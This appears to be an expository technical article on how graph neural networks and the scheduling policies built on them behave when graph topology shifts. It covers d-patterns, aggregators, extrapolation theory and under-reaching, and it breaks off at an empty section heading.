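# How graph neural networks fail when graph structure changes, and what this means for policies built on them

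## Graphs, message passing and policies: the background

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which links two nodes. The nodes and edges can be atoms and bonds in a molecule, substations and lines in a power grid, or tasks and their dependencies in a computing job. Some GNNs make predictions, such as whether a molecule will stop HIV from replicating. Others form the first part of a policy, a function that maps the state of a problem to an action, such as which task a data centre should run next. Such a policy trains on one collection of graphs and then has to work on others, whose structure may be quite different.

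Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For a task, these might be the work remaining and a flag for whether it can start yet. Edges can have features too. Software stores the graph as a feature matrix, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix, whose entry for a pair of nodes is 1 if an edge links them and 0 if not. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. If edges have a direction, incoming and outgoing edges are counted separately.

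### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node gathers its neighbours' vectors and updates its own, a step known as message passing. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer *k* computes for a node *v*

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

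where *N(v)* is the set of neighbours of *v* and the starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's features. COMBINE usually contains a small neural network with learned weights. AGGREGATE, the aggregator, has to give the same result in whatever order the neighbours come, which is why most designs use a sum, a mean or a maximum. The vector that comes out of the last layer is the node's embedding. If the task concerns the whole graph, a further function, the readout, combines all the node embeddings into one, typically by adding or averaging them. The part of a model that produces embeddings is its encoder.

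A GNN uses the same weights at every node, so a trained GNN can run on a graph it has never seen. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) explains that, in policies for managing a railway, the learned parameters act on feature vectors rather than node numbers, so a bigger network only means a bigger adjacency matrix. A policy with a fixed weight for each numbered agent has no weight for an agent added later. Sharing weights across nodes makes zero-shot transfer (use on new graphs without further training) possible, but doesn't guarantee good output. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) split a layer into where information moves and what information moves. In a plain GNN, the edges determine where information moves, so a new graph changes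 this immediately, while the weights that shape the messages stay as they were at the end of training.

The choice of aggregator affects which neighbourhoods a graph neural network can tell apart. If a node's neighbours hold the numbers 1 and 4, the sum is 5, the mean 2.5 and the maximum 4. If each value appears twice, giving 1, 1, 4 and 4, only the sum changes. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that a sum, applied after a suitable transformation of each vector, can distinguish any two collections of neighbours of bounded size, provided the features come from a countable set. A mean preserves only the proportions of the different vectors, and a maximum preserves only which ones occur.

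When all nodes have identical features, the mean or maximum of a node's neighbours is that same feature vector, so every node ends up with the same embedding regardless of the edges. Xu and colleagues showed this on two datasets of Reddit graphs, where they gave every node the same feature. On the two-class dataset, GNNs with a mean aggregator scored 50.0%, which is chance, while their best network with a sum aggregator scored 92.4%. With five classes, the scores were 20.0% and 57.5%. Using node degrees as features raised the mean aggregator's two-class score only to 71.2%. These results concern telling graphs apart, and Xu and colleagues note that their theory does not directly address generalisation. An aggregator whose output changes with each extra neighbour also passes the effects of unfamiliar neighbour counts to the layers above.

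Information travels one step per layer. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its neighbours, and after two, it also depends on their neighbours. Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a network with *L* layers uses only the surroundings within *L* steps of each node. Those surroundings are the node's receptive field. If two nodes have identical receptive fields, no choice of weights will give them different embeddings.

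### The shape of a job

Much of the evidence about policies comes from scheduling, where tasks form a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each edge runs from a parent task to a child task that must wait for it, and no path leads back to its start. Branching is the number of children a task has.

Hattay, Ngole Mboula and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling*, a test of learned schedulers on job graphs of an unfamiliar shape, describe a job by a few measures. To find its levels, put every task without parents on the first level and every other task one level below its deepest parent. The depth of the job is the number of levels, and its width is the number of tasks on the fullest one. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks with the most total work. Dividing the total work *W* of the job by the work $L_{CP}$ on its critical path gives the parallelism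 ratio:

$$\Phi = \frac{W}{L_{CP}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the job must run wholly in sequence. A large ratio means that many machines can share the work.

Two small jobs illustrate these measures. Each has eight tasks, and each task takes one unit of work. The first job is a chain, where each task after the first can start only when the previous one finishes. The second is a fan, where six parallel tasks can start only when a source task finishes, and a sink task can start only when all six finish.

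| | Chain | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 8 | 3 |
| Width | 1 | 6 |
| Most children of any task | 1 | 6 |
| Work on the critical path | 8 | 3 |
| Parallelism ratio | 1 | 8/3 |

A job's makespan is the time from its start to the end of its last task. If each machine does one unit of work per unit of time, the chain's makespan is 8 however many machines are free. The fan's is 8 on one machine, 5 on two and 3 on six.

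If every task in both jobs has the same features and messages pass both ways along the edges, a mean or maximum aggregator gives all sixteen tasks the same embedding, and the readout returns the same vector for both jobs. With a sum aggregator, one layer separates the fan's source and sink, which have six neighbours each, from the ends of the chain, which have one. The tasks in the middle of the chain and the fan's parallel tasks all have two neighbours, so they share an embedding until a second layer brings in their neighbours' neighbours. Identical features are a worst case, since working schedulers supply features such as readiness flags and remaining work, which break many of the ties.

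### Kinds of shift

A topology shift is a difference between training and test graphs in how edges connect the nodes. The move from the chain to the fan is a clean example, since the number of tasks and their features stay fixed. If each task in the chain instead needed ten units of work, the node features would shift. A change in size alone is harder to construct. Two separate copies of the fan would be an example, because they double the number of tasks and leave every neighbourhood unchanged. Lengthening the chain would also change its depth.

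Surveys classify distribution shifts on graphs differently. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists structure, size and features separately. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts graph size as part of topology and notes that topology and features may shift separately or together. Often, a change in topology almost inevitably changes the features too. The railway policies' input features include measures such as a node's degree centrality, so a new railway line alters the features as well as the edges.

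There is a separate question of whether the right answer for a given graph has changed. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph models on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training set, give the standard definitions. Write *X* for the input, here the whole graph with its features, and *Y* for the label. In a covariate shift the inputs change and the rule stays:

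$$P^{train}(X) \neq P^{test}(X), \qquad P^{train}(Y \mid X) = P^{test}(Y \mid X)$$

In a concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Suppose the label of a job is its shortest possible makespan when there are more than enough machines. Changing the job from a chain to a fan lowers the label from 8 to 3, but the label is still the total work on the critical path, so the shift is covariate. If the data centre then moves to slower links, so that every transfer of data between machines takes time, the same fan may have a longer shortest possible makespan, which would be a concept shift. A topology shift in the strict sense is a covariate shift. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) defines structure shift as a change in the joint distribution of adjacency matrix and labels while $P(Y \mid G)$, the relation between the graph *G* and its label, stays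 the same.

Gui and colleagues build their concept shifts by changing which irrelevant features go with which labels, and find that this inevitably changes the distribution of inputs somewhat too. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that purely covariate or purely concept shifts rarely happen in practice. That is a fair criticism of benchmarks, but the distinction is still useful. Under a covariate shift, one function is right for both sets of graphs, so a network could in principle have learned it. But ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data, which does not directly favour that function over others that fit the training graphs equally well.

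Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers also apply these definitions to embeddings, replacing $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(Y \mid H)$, the relation between embedding *H* and label. An embedding's meaning changes, in this sense, when $P(Y \mid H)$ changes. The mean aggregator above gave the chain and the fan the same embedding. A model trained on the chain would have learned to associate that embedding with a makespan of 8, but on the fan the makespan is 3. For the part of the model that takes embeddings as input, $P(Y \mid H)$ has therefore changed, even though the relation between graphs and makespans has not.

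### From embeddings to actions

In a policy, that part is usually a scorer. Decima, the scheduler that Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, built for clusters running the data-processing system Spark, is an early and clear example. Its encoder computes an embedding for every node of a job's DAG (a node is a "stage", a batch of identical tasks), one for every job, and one for the cluster as a whole. A small neural network turns the three into a single number $q_v$, the priority of stage *v*. The softmax function then converts the priorities of the stages that can run now into probabilities:

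$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(q_v)}{\sum_u \exp(q_u)}$$

Two runnable stages with scores of 2 and 1 would get probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A second scorer sets the maximum number of worker processes for the chosen stage's job.

Decima's encoder departs from the layered scheme in one respect. Messages start at the last stages of a job and climb from child to parent until they reach the first, so each embedding can draw on everything downstream, with no fixed number of layers to limit the distance. Mao and colleagues wanted the encoder to be able to express the critical path, which obeys the recursion

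$$cp(v) = work(v) + \max_{u} cp(u)$$

with the maximum running over the children of *v*. A plain sum over children cannot compute that maximum, so they apply one learned function to each child's vector before the sum and another after it. With the right exponential and logarithm in those two places, the sum comes as close to a maximum as one likes.

No one tells the encoder to compute critical paths, however. Reinforcement learning adjusts encoder and scorers together, from rewards alone. After each action in a simulated cluster, Decima receives a penalty equal to the time since the last action multiplied by the number of jobs in the system. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, then changes all the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ by

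$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k, a_k)\left(\sum_{k' \geq k} r_{k'} - b_k\right)$$

Here $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step *k*, $r_{k'}$ is the reward at step $k'$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $b_k$ is the average total reward from that step on. Actions that led to better results than average become more likely. The trained policy had only 12,736 parameters and cut average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules on a 25-node cluster. But its embeddings were learned entirely from the rewards on the training jobs.

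Scheduling policies clearly have to handle changing graphs, because every new job brings its own DAG. In traffic routing, links fail and operators add new ones. Power companies switch lines in and out, so *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) tests its policies for dispatching stored energy on grids reconfigured after training. In tour planning, every new set of stops is a new graph. Policies for tour planning usually have the same parts as Decima: message-passing layers, embeddings, scores, and probabilities over the next change to the solution. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this design for optimisation problems in general.

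Hattay and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Qitian Wu and colleagues for the worry that when topology changes "the whole representation can break down". The two small jobs show that whether a policy also breaks down is a separate question. An encoder trained only on chains might estimate the critical path by adding up the children's values instead of taking the largest. No task in a chain has more than one child, so the sum and the maximum agree, and training on chains can't expose the mistake. The encoder gives the chain its correct value of 8, but it gives the fan 13 when the true value is 3.

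If the fan is the only job waiting, this error is harmless, because only the source can run and any score will select it. If the chain is also waiting and one machine is free, a policy that starts with the longest critical path will pick the fan when, by its own rule, it should pick the chain. Yet if that machine is the only one, the two jobs together take sixteen units of time in either order, so the makespan is no worse. There are therefore two questions to ask when a graph changes shape: do the embeddings fail, and does the policy then perform worse?

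## What is proved about neighbourhoods the network has not seen

Some theorems show that a GNN can fit its training graphs perfectly and still give any answer at all on other graphs. Others guarantee that outputs carry over from small graphs to large ones. These results are compatible because they concern different aggregators, training methods and families of graphs.

### d-patterns

A GNN with *d* layers can use only part of the information within *d* steps of a node. It can't detect, for example, whether the node belongs to a triangle. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya et al., 2021) calls the part it can use the node's *d*-pattern and defines it recursively. A node's 0-pattern is its feature. For larger *d*, its *d*-pattern consists of its own (*d*−1)-pattern and the (*d*−1)-patterns of its neighbours, with how many neighbours have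 each one. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours.

Here are the patterns in the chain and the fan of eight tasks, ignoring features and the direction of the edges:

| Tasks | Number | Degree (1-pattern) | Neighbours' degrees (added by the 2-pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: the two ends | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chain: next to an end | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
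| Chain: the rest | 4 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Fan: source and sink | 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Fan: parallel tasks | 6 | 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose a model trains only on the chain. Two of the fan's 8 nodes have degree 6, which no task in the chain has, so their 1-patterns are unseen. The six parallel tasks have degree 2, like most of the chain, but both of their neighbours have degree 6, so all 8 nodes have unseen 2-patterns. The unseen share can never fall as *d* grows, because each *d*-pattern includes the (*d*−1)-pattern of the same node. Adding layers so that a network can use more of a graph can therefore also make more of a new graph unfamiliar.

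Patterns are the right unit because a *d*-layer GNN always gives equal outputs to nodes with equal *d*-patterns, as Yehudai and colleagues show by restating a 2019 theorem by Morris and colleagues. If a model is trained on one fan and then run on two separate copies of it, each task therefore keeps the embedding it had in the original fan.

They also prove a converse. For any finite set of *d*-patterns from graphs of limited degree, and any choice of a number for each pattern, some GNN with *d*+2 layers outputs exactly those numbers. In their construction, the first *d* layers map each pattern to a different vector, and the last two ignore the neighbours and map each vector to its number. The layers need a width of at most the larger of $(N+1)^d\,|C|$ and $2\sqrt{|P|}$, where *N* is the highest degree, |*C*| the number of different features and |*P*| the number of patterns. For the five 2-patterns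 in the table, that width is 49, so a network of ordinary size can output any chosen numbers for them.

### Perfect in training, wrong elsewhere

The main theorem of Yehudai and colleagues follows from that freedom. It assumes that the training and test distributions each contain finitely many graphs, and that every test graph has at least one node whose *d*-pattern never occurs in training. It also assumes that the task is to predict a number for a whole graph, and that some *d*-layer GNN solves it on all the training and test graphs. Then there is another GNN, with at most *d*+3 layers, that solves the task perfectly on the training graphs but has an error as large as you like on every test graph.

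The proof starts from the network that works and adds one entry to each node's embedding. This entry is 0 if the node's pattern occurs in training and 1 if it doesn't. A sum readout adds up these entries, so the total is 0 for every training graph and at least 1 for every test graph. The last layer multiplies the total by a huge number and adds the result to the answer.

Suppose the task is to count edges. A correct network computes each node's degree, adds the degrees and halves the result, which gives 7 for the chain and 12 for the fan. A faulty network could output the degree at nodes of degree 1 or 2, but 1,000 at nodes of degree 6. It would still give 7 for the chain, but would give (12 + 2,000)/2, or 1,006, for the fan.

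For tasks that need an answer at each node, a second theorem relates the error to how far the patterns differ. For any small ε, some network with *d*+2 layers is wrong on less than a share ε of the training nodes, and on this share of the test nodes:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{A:\,P_{train}(A)<\varepsilon} P_{test}(A)$$

Here *A* runs over sets of *d*-patterns, and *P*(*A*) is the share of nodes whose pattern is in *A*. If we train on the chain and test on the fan, a small enough ε gives a share of 1/4 for 1-patterns and 1 for 2-patterns. Yehudai and colleagues also consider random graphs in which each pair of nodes is connected with a fixed probability. Doubling the number of nodes then doubles the average degree, and for large graphs, the original and doubled graphs almost certainly share no patterns beyond the nodes' own features.

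The theorems prove that some weights fit the training graphs perfectly but fail on unseen neighbourhoods. Any sufficiently flexible model has the same weakness. For example, a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through every training point and take any values in between. But weights that solve the task everywhere also fit the training graphs perfectly, and the theorems don't show that training tends to find the weights that fail. Yehudai and colleagues relied mainly on experiments to study which weights training finds.

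The theorems also assume that node features come from a finite list, and that edges run both ways and have no features. Schedulers don't fit the finite-list assumption well, since the work remaining in a task can be any positive number. If patterns had to match exactly, nearly every task in every new job would have an unseen pattern, even in jobs that the scheduler handles well. A count of unseen patterns is informative only if the features are coarse enough for patterns to recur.

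### A case where training does go wrong

There is one small case in which Yehudai and colleagues prove that training itself fails. The network has a single linear layer and a sum readout, every node has the feature 1, and the task is again to count edges. Let $w_1$ be the weight on a node's own feature, $w_2$ the weight on the sum of its neighbours' features, and *b* a constant. On a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, the output is

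$$n(w_1 + b) + 2m\,w_2$$

This equals *m* on every graph only if $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. But training on the chain of eight tasks requires only that $8(w_1+b) + 14w_2 = 7$, which infinitely many weights satisfy. With $w_1 + b = 7/8$ and $w_2 = 0$, for example, the output depends only on the number of tasks, so the network predicts 7 edges for the fan, which has 12.

Gradient descent with small steps converges to the solution nearest its starting point. From a random start, it has zero probability of reaching the general solution. If the weights start at zero, $w_1$ and *b* both end at about 0.17 and $w_2$ at about 0.30, and the network predicts about 10 edges for the fan.

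Adding training graphs helps only if they vary in the quantity that separates right from wrong solutions, which here is the ratio of nodes to edges. Every ring has as many edges as nodes, so a network could train on rings of every size and the ambiguity would remain. Two chains of different lengths remove it, because the ratio is 8/7 for a chain of eight nodes and 9/8 for a chain of nine, and only the general solution fits both.

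Penalising large weights doesn't reliably fix the problem either. On the chain, a penalty on the squares of the weights favours the wrong solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. A penalty on their absolute values would favour the right one, but only because the chain has more than half as many edges as nodes. The strongest positive results also use this second kind of penalty, which pushes weights to exactly zero.

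### How width changes magnitudes

Higher node degrees also change the size of the numbers inside a network with a sum aggregator. In a simple example, every node starts with the value 1, all weights are 1, and each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. If every node has degree *k*, each layer multiplies all values by *k*. After three layers, the value is 2³ = 8 on a graph of degree 2 and 10³ = 1,000 on a graph of degree 10. With a mean aggregator, it is 1 on both graphs, which keeps the values in the range seen in training but discards the number of neighbours.

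On the chain, three sum layers give values between 3 and 8. On the fan, they give 72 at the source and sink and 24 at each parallel task. Even the parallel tasks, whose own degree appeared in training, get three times the largest training value. Real networks have learned weights that may shrink these numbers, and many also rescale them. Still, any layer that follows a plain sum receives inputs well outside the range it trained on.

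### Straight lines outside the training range

How a trained network handles such inputs depends on its learned functions. In most GNNs these are small ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, *x*). In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of such a network soon becomes nearly linear along any direction from the origin once it leaves the training range. At a point *tv* in direction *v*, the slope of the output along *v* approaches a constant as *t* grows, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

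Any ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it becomes linear far enough out in any direction. The theorem shows how quickly a network trained by gradient descent becomes linear as its inputs move further out. It covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. In the paper's experiments, ordinary finite networks behaved the same way.

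Suppose the right output for a node is the square of its degree, and the training data contain only nodes of degree 1 and 2. A network that fits both points and continues in a straight line gives 16 at degree 6, where the right answer is 36. But Xu and colleagues prove that a network of this kind learns a linear function everywhere, provided the training data extend in all directions from the origin.

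Two proved results concern GNNs that find the highest degree in a graph. A GNN with a sum aggregator and a sum readout doesn't extrapolate well on this task, because its learned functions would have to compute the maximum, which isn't linear. If the readout takes a maximum instead, the sum over neighbours gives each node's degree, the readout picks the highest, and the learned part is linear. This GNN learns the task for all graphs, provided all nodes have the same feature and the training graphs are varied enough.

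"Varied enough" has an exact meaning here. For each training graph, take the highest degree *g*, the lowest degree *g'*, and the numbers of nodes $N_{max}$ and $N_{min}$ that have them. The vectors

$$(g,\; g',\; g\,N_{max},\; g'N_{min})$$

must together span four dimensions. The chain of eight tasks gives (2, 1, 12, 2) and a chain of nine gives (2, 1, 14, 2). Only the third number ever changes with length, so chains alone can't meet the condition, however many there are. Xu and colleagues list rings, ladders and graphs with one uniform degree as other families that fail it. The fan with six parallel tasks gives (6, 2, 12, 12), and one with five gives (5, 2, 10, 10). These two vectors and the two from the chains are linearly independent, so two chains and two fans are enough.

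### Building the algorithm into the network

The same reasoning explains why some GNNs do well on graphs much larger than those they trained on. The standard example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. It keeps, for every node *u*, the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most *k* edges, and updates it by

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in N(u)} \left[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\right]$$

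where *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the edge. A GNN with a minimum aggregator has the same form, with a small learned network in place of the square brackets. All that this network has to learn is addition, which is linear. With a sum aggregator, it would have to learn functions that somehow turn a sum into a minimum. It can approximate those within the training range, but it will usually get them wrong outside.

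Xu and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis they call linear algorithmic alignment. They conjecture that if a network would compute the right function with each of its learned parts replaced by some linear function, then there is a training set from which gradient descent learns that function, even beyond the training range. Any non-linear steps must therefore be built into the architecture or the input features. They proved this only for the highest-degree task, and their evidence for shortest paths is experimental.

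The critical path of a job follows the same kind of recursion, with a maximum instead of the minimum. With a maximum aggregator, the network would only have to learn addition, and it could not make the mistake of summing the children's values. Decima's encoder instead has to approximate the maximum with its learned functions. If the hypothesis is right, that approximation could be good on the training jobs and get worse on wider ones.

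Stronger theorems have followed for shortest paths. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, train a GNN with a minimum aggregator on a few small graphs, most of them simple paths. The training objective adds a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero weights. They prove that any network whose objective value is close enough to the minimum carries out *K* steps of Bellman–Ford, with a proportionally small error, on graphs of any size or structure whose edge lengths add up to no more than a preset limit.

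The proof relies on counting non-zero weights. A network needs a certain minimum number of them to carry out *K* steps of the algorithm, and the training graphs are chosen so that no network with fewer fits those graphs. Any network near the optimum must therefore have the same structure as the algorithm, and the remaining training examples determine the values of its weights. The bad solutions described by Yehudai and colleagues use extra weights to recognise unfamiliar patterns, so a penalty on non-zero weights increases their loss.

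Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, reduce the training set to *K*+1 paths and replace the penalty with one that gradient descent can handle directly. The price is that the edge lengths in those paths, and the strength of the penalty, grow exponentially with *K*. They also give a more general argument, which covers algorithms such as minimum spanning trees and versions of the knapsack problem. Let *f* be the trained network, *f\** the right function, *x* a new graph and $x_i$ the training graph closest to it. Then

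$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The outer terms are small if *x* is close to $x_i$ and neither function changes quickly between similar graphs. So the guarantee requires a limit on how sensitive the network is, which a penalty can enforce, and a finite training set with a member close to every possible graph.

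Wittig and colleagues prove that such training sets exist for GNNs with a mean, maximum or minimum aggregator, and for a "normalised" sum, which divides by the number of nodes in the graph. For a plain sum, they exist only if the degree is capped. A plain sum can compute the degree, so any two graphs whose degrees differ by 1 must be at least some fixed distance apart. With unlimited degrees there are infinitely many such graphs, and no finite set comes close to all of them. This method therefore can't give a guarantee for plain sums when degrees are uncapped, though that doesn't prove that they fail.

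The results are limited as evidence about policies. They assume the network has already reached a low enough value of the objective, and Wittig and colleagues say they don't guarantee that gradient descent gets there. The results also rely on a designed set of training graphs. A scheduler trained on whatever jobs a data centre ran last year has no such set, and if those jobs were all chains, its training data may contain nothing close to a fan. Finally, the theorems concern known algorithms that run in polynomial time. No one can specify which algorithm a scheduling policy should match, because the purpose of learning is to find a good one.

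### Graphs that share a limit

Another line of theory concerns when a GNN gives nearly the same output on two graphs of different sizes. Its usual tool is the graphon, a symmetric function *W*(*u*, *v*) whose inputs and values lie between 0 and 1. Sampling a graph from a graphon means giving each node a number between 0 and 1, then connecting each pair of nodes with probability *W*(*u*, *v*), where *u* and *v* are their numbers. For example, if *W* is 0.4 everywhere, each pair has an edge with probability 0.4. A sequence of growing graphs converges to a graphon if the density of every small motif, such as an edge or a triangle, converges to the value the graphon implies.

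The first of these results, in *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), held only for graphs whose edge weights come straight from the graphon, without randomness. Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2021), in *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, extended it to random graphs. They define a version of the GNN, Φ, that runs on the graphon itself, and compare each graph with that:

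$$\|\Phi(G_1) - \Phi(G_2)\| \le \|\Phi(G_1) - \Phi(W)\| + \|\Phi(W) - \Phi(G_2)\|$$

Both terms on the right shrink as the graphs grow, so a GNN trained on a moderately large graph gives almost the same output on a much larger one from the same graphon. However, the bound is looser for the graph filters that can make the finest distinctions, which are those that respond very differently to nearby eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix.

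The graphon results rely on a normalised sum, so they don't contradict Yehudai and colleagues. When graphs drawn from the graphon with constant value 0.4 grow from 50 nodes to 200, the average degree rises from about 20 to about 80. Almost every pattern is then new, and some network with a plain sum fits the small graphs and fails on the large ones. But if every node has the same feature, 1, the normalised sum is about 0.4 at every node at both sizes, so the larger graphs produce no unfamiliar values.

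An output that stays the same is useful only if the right answer stays the same too. In this example, the number of edges rises from about 490 to about 7,960. A network whose output converges can learn the density of edges but not their number.

Sparse graphs are a bigger problem for the theory, and job graphs are usually sparse. A chain of *n* tasks has *n*−1 edges and a fan has 2(*n*−2), while the number of possible edges grows with the square of *n*. The edge density of both families therefore goes to zero as *n* grows, and both converge to the graphon that is zero everywhere. By this definition, long chains and wide fans are similar. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) points out that a GNN with a normalised sum gives roughly the same output for all sparse graphs, because it divides a sum over a few neighbours by the number of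 nodes in the whole graph. Such a network transfers from chains to fans only in the sense that it barely distinguishes them.

Theories for sparse graphs are less general than those for dense graphs. *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) notes that dense random graphs have a universal limit object, but no one knows of one for sparse graphs. A common substitute is the local limit, which describes the surroundings of a node picked at random. The paper defines these surroundings by colour refinement, a procedure that separates nodes exactly as *d*-patterns do. Under this definition, two families of sparse graphs are similar if their *d*-patterns occur in similar proportions, which returns to the question Yehudai and colleagues started with.

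*Spectral Convergence of Sparse Bipartite Graphs via the Line-Graphon* (2026) instead replaces a graph with its line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original and links two nodes if the corresponding edges meet. A star's line graph is dense because all the star's edges meet at its centre, so graphon theory applies again. The fan's line graph is dense for much the same reason. But the line graph of a chain is just a slightly shorter chain, which is still too sparse for graphon theory to help.

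Amran and colleagues treat each graph as an operator that acts on node features, which lets a single theory cover sparse and dense graphs of all sizes. They prove that similar graphs get similar outputs, but the proof requires the operators to have a bounded norm. When the network takes a plain sum over neighbours, the norm is the largest degree in the graph, so it exceeds any bound as fans keep getting wider.

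### Which kind of growth, and from which family

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general account of when outputs carry over. Before asking whether a model transfers, one has to decide which small inputs count as equivalent to which large ones. Duplicating every element, as in the earlier example of 1 and 4, changes the sum but not the mean or the maximum. Adding zeros to get 1, 4, 0 and 0 leaves the sum at 5 but halves the mean. So each aggregator suits tasks where the kinds of growth that leave its output unchanged also leave the correct answer unchanged.

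Some properties of a job call for a maximum and others for a sum. If every task in the fan is replaced by two copies, with each copy of a parent linked to each copy of its child, the work on the critical path is still 3, which is consistent with a maximum. The total work rises from 8 to 16, which is consistent with a sum. A scheduler that needs the parallelism ratio needs both a maximum and a sum, because the ratio depends on both quantities.

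Once the equivalence is settled, Levin and colleagues show that transferability is the same thing as continuity. For two graphs *x* and *y* of any sizes, the outputs of a suitable model satisfy

$$\text{distance}(f(x), f(y)) \le L \cdot \text{distance}(x, y)$$

where *L* measures how sensitive the model is. From this they derive a bound on the error for large graphs after training on small ones. It shrinks as the training graphs become larger and more numerous, provided that the small and large graphs are samples from the same distribution of limit objects. If the new graphs come from a different distribution, the distance between the two enters the bound as well, and no amount of extra training data from the old one removes it.

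The newest work makes the same assumption openly. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, study a model that learns from one large graph and then has to label the nodes of new ones. They split its excess error into three parts:

$$R(\hat h) - R^* \le 2\sup_h \left|R^{(n)}(h) - R(h)\right| + 2\sup_h \left|\hat R(h) - R^{(n)}(h)\right| + \left(R^{H} - R^*\right)$$

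Here $\hat R$ is the error on the training graph, $R^{(n)}$ is the expected error on graphs of that size, and $R$ is the value $R^{(n)}$ approaches as graphs grow. The first part, which is specific to graphs, measures how much the expected error still changes with size. The second is the usual error from having limited data. The third is the gap between the error of the best available model, $R^H$, and that of the best possible model, $R^*$. For some kinds of random graph, the expected error never converges for any model, so $R$ does not exist and cannot be bounded.

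All of these quantities are defined for a single random-graph model that generates both the training graphs and the graphs the network is used on, whatever their size. Keriven and Viegas work out the case where each node has a hidden variable and the probability of an edge depends on the hidden variables of its two ends. The decomposition covers growth within such a model, but it has no term for a change to a different model, such as when a data centre's jobs change from chains to fans.

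## What is known about dependency chains longer than the network's reach

A GNN can also fail on a graph whose neighbourhoods all resemble those in its training data. The clearest case is a long chain of dependent tasks, because a GNN with a fixed number of layers can't pass information from one end to the other.

### How far K layers reach

Before the first layer, a node's vector holds only its own features. Each layer combines the node's vector with those of its neighbours, which are one step away, so each layer extends the range of information the vector can depend on by at most one step. After *K* layers, the vector depends only on what lies within *K* steps of the node. A *K*-layer network therefore gives a node *v* the same embedding in any two graphs that differ only beyond *K* steps from *v*.

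Tasks 1 and 8, the ends of the eight-task chain, are seven steps apart, and with three layers the embedding of task 1 depends only on tasks 1 to 4. Even the middle embeddings don't cover the whole chain, since task 4's depends on tasks 1 to 7 and task 5's on tasks 2 to 8. If task 8 needs 100 units of work instead of 1, the critical path grows from 8 to 107, but the embedding of task 1, the only task that can run, stays the same. In the fan, every task is within two steps of every other, so two layers cover the whole job, and testing a three-layer network only on fans will not reveal the limit.

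Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, call this limit under-reaching. It differs from the failures that Yehudai and colleagues describe, which require unseen patterns. If a chain of tasks with identical features grows from 8 tasks to 80, every 3-pattern in the longer chain already occurs in the shorter one. A three-layer network still gives the first task the same embedding in both chains, so no scorer can use that embedding to output 8 for one chain and 80 for the other.

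### What a global readout restores

A readout covers the whole graph however few layers the network has. With a sum readout, a network can count the tasks in a job and add up their work. If every job is a single chain, this total work is also the length of the critical path.

A readout doesn't restore how distant parts of the graph fit together. For example, a job made of two separate chains of 16 tasks and a job made of a chain of 8 and a chain of 24 both have 32 tasks and four chain ends. A three-layer network produces the same embeddings in the same numbers for both jobs. Any readout therefore returns the same vector for both, though the critical path is 16 tasks long in the first job and 24 in the second.

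A readout also does not help to choose between tasks in the same job, because all of the job's tasks share the same readout. In the second job, the first tasks of the short and long chains have equal embeddings, so a scorer that takes a task's embedding and the readout as input gives them equal priority.

### Many messages in one vector

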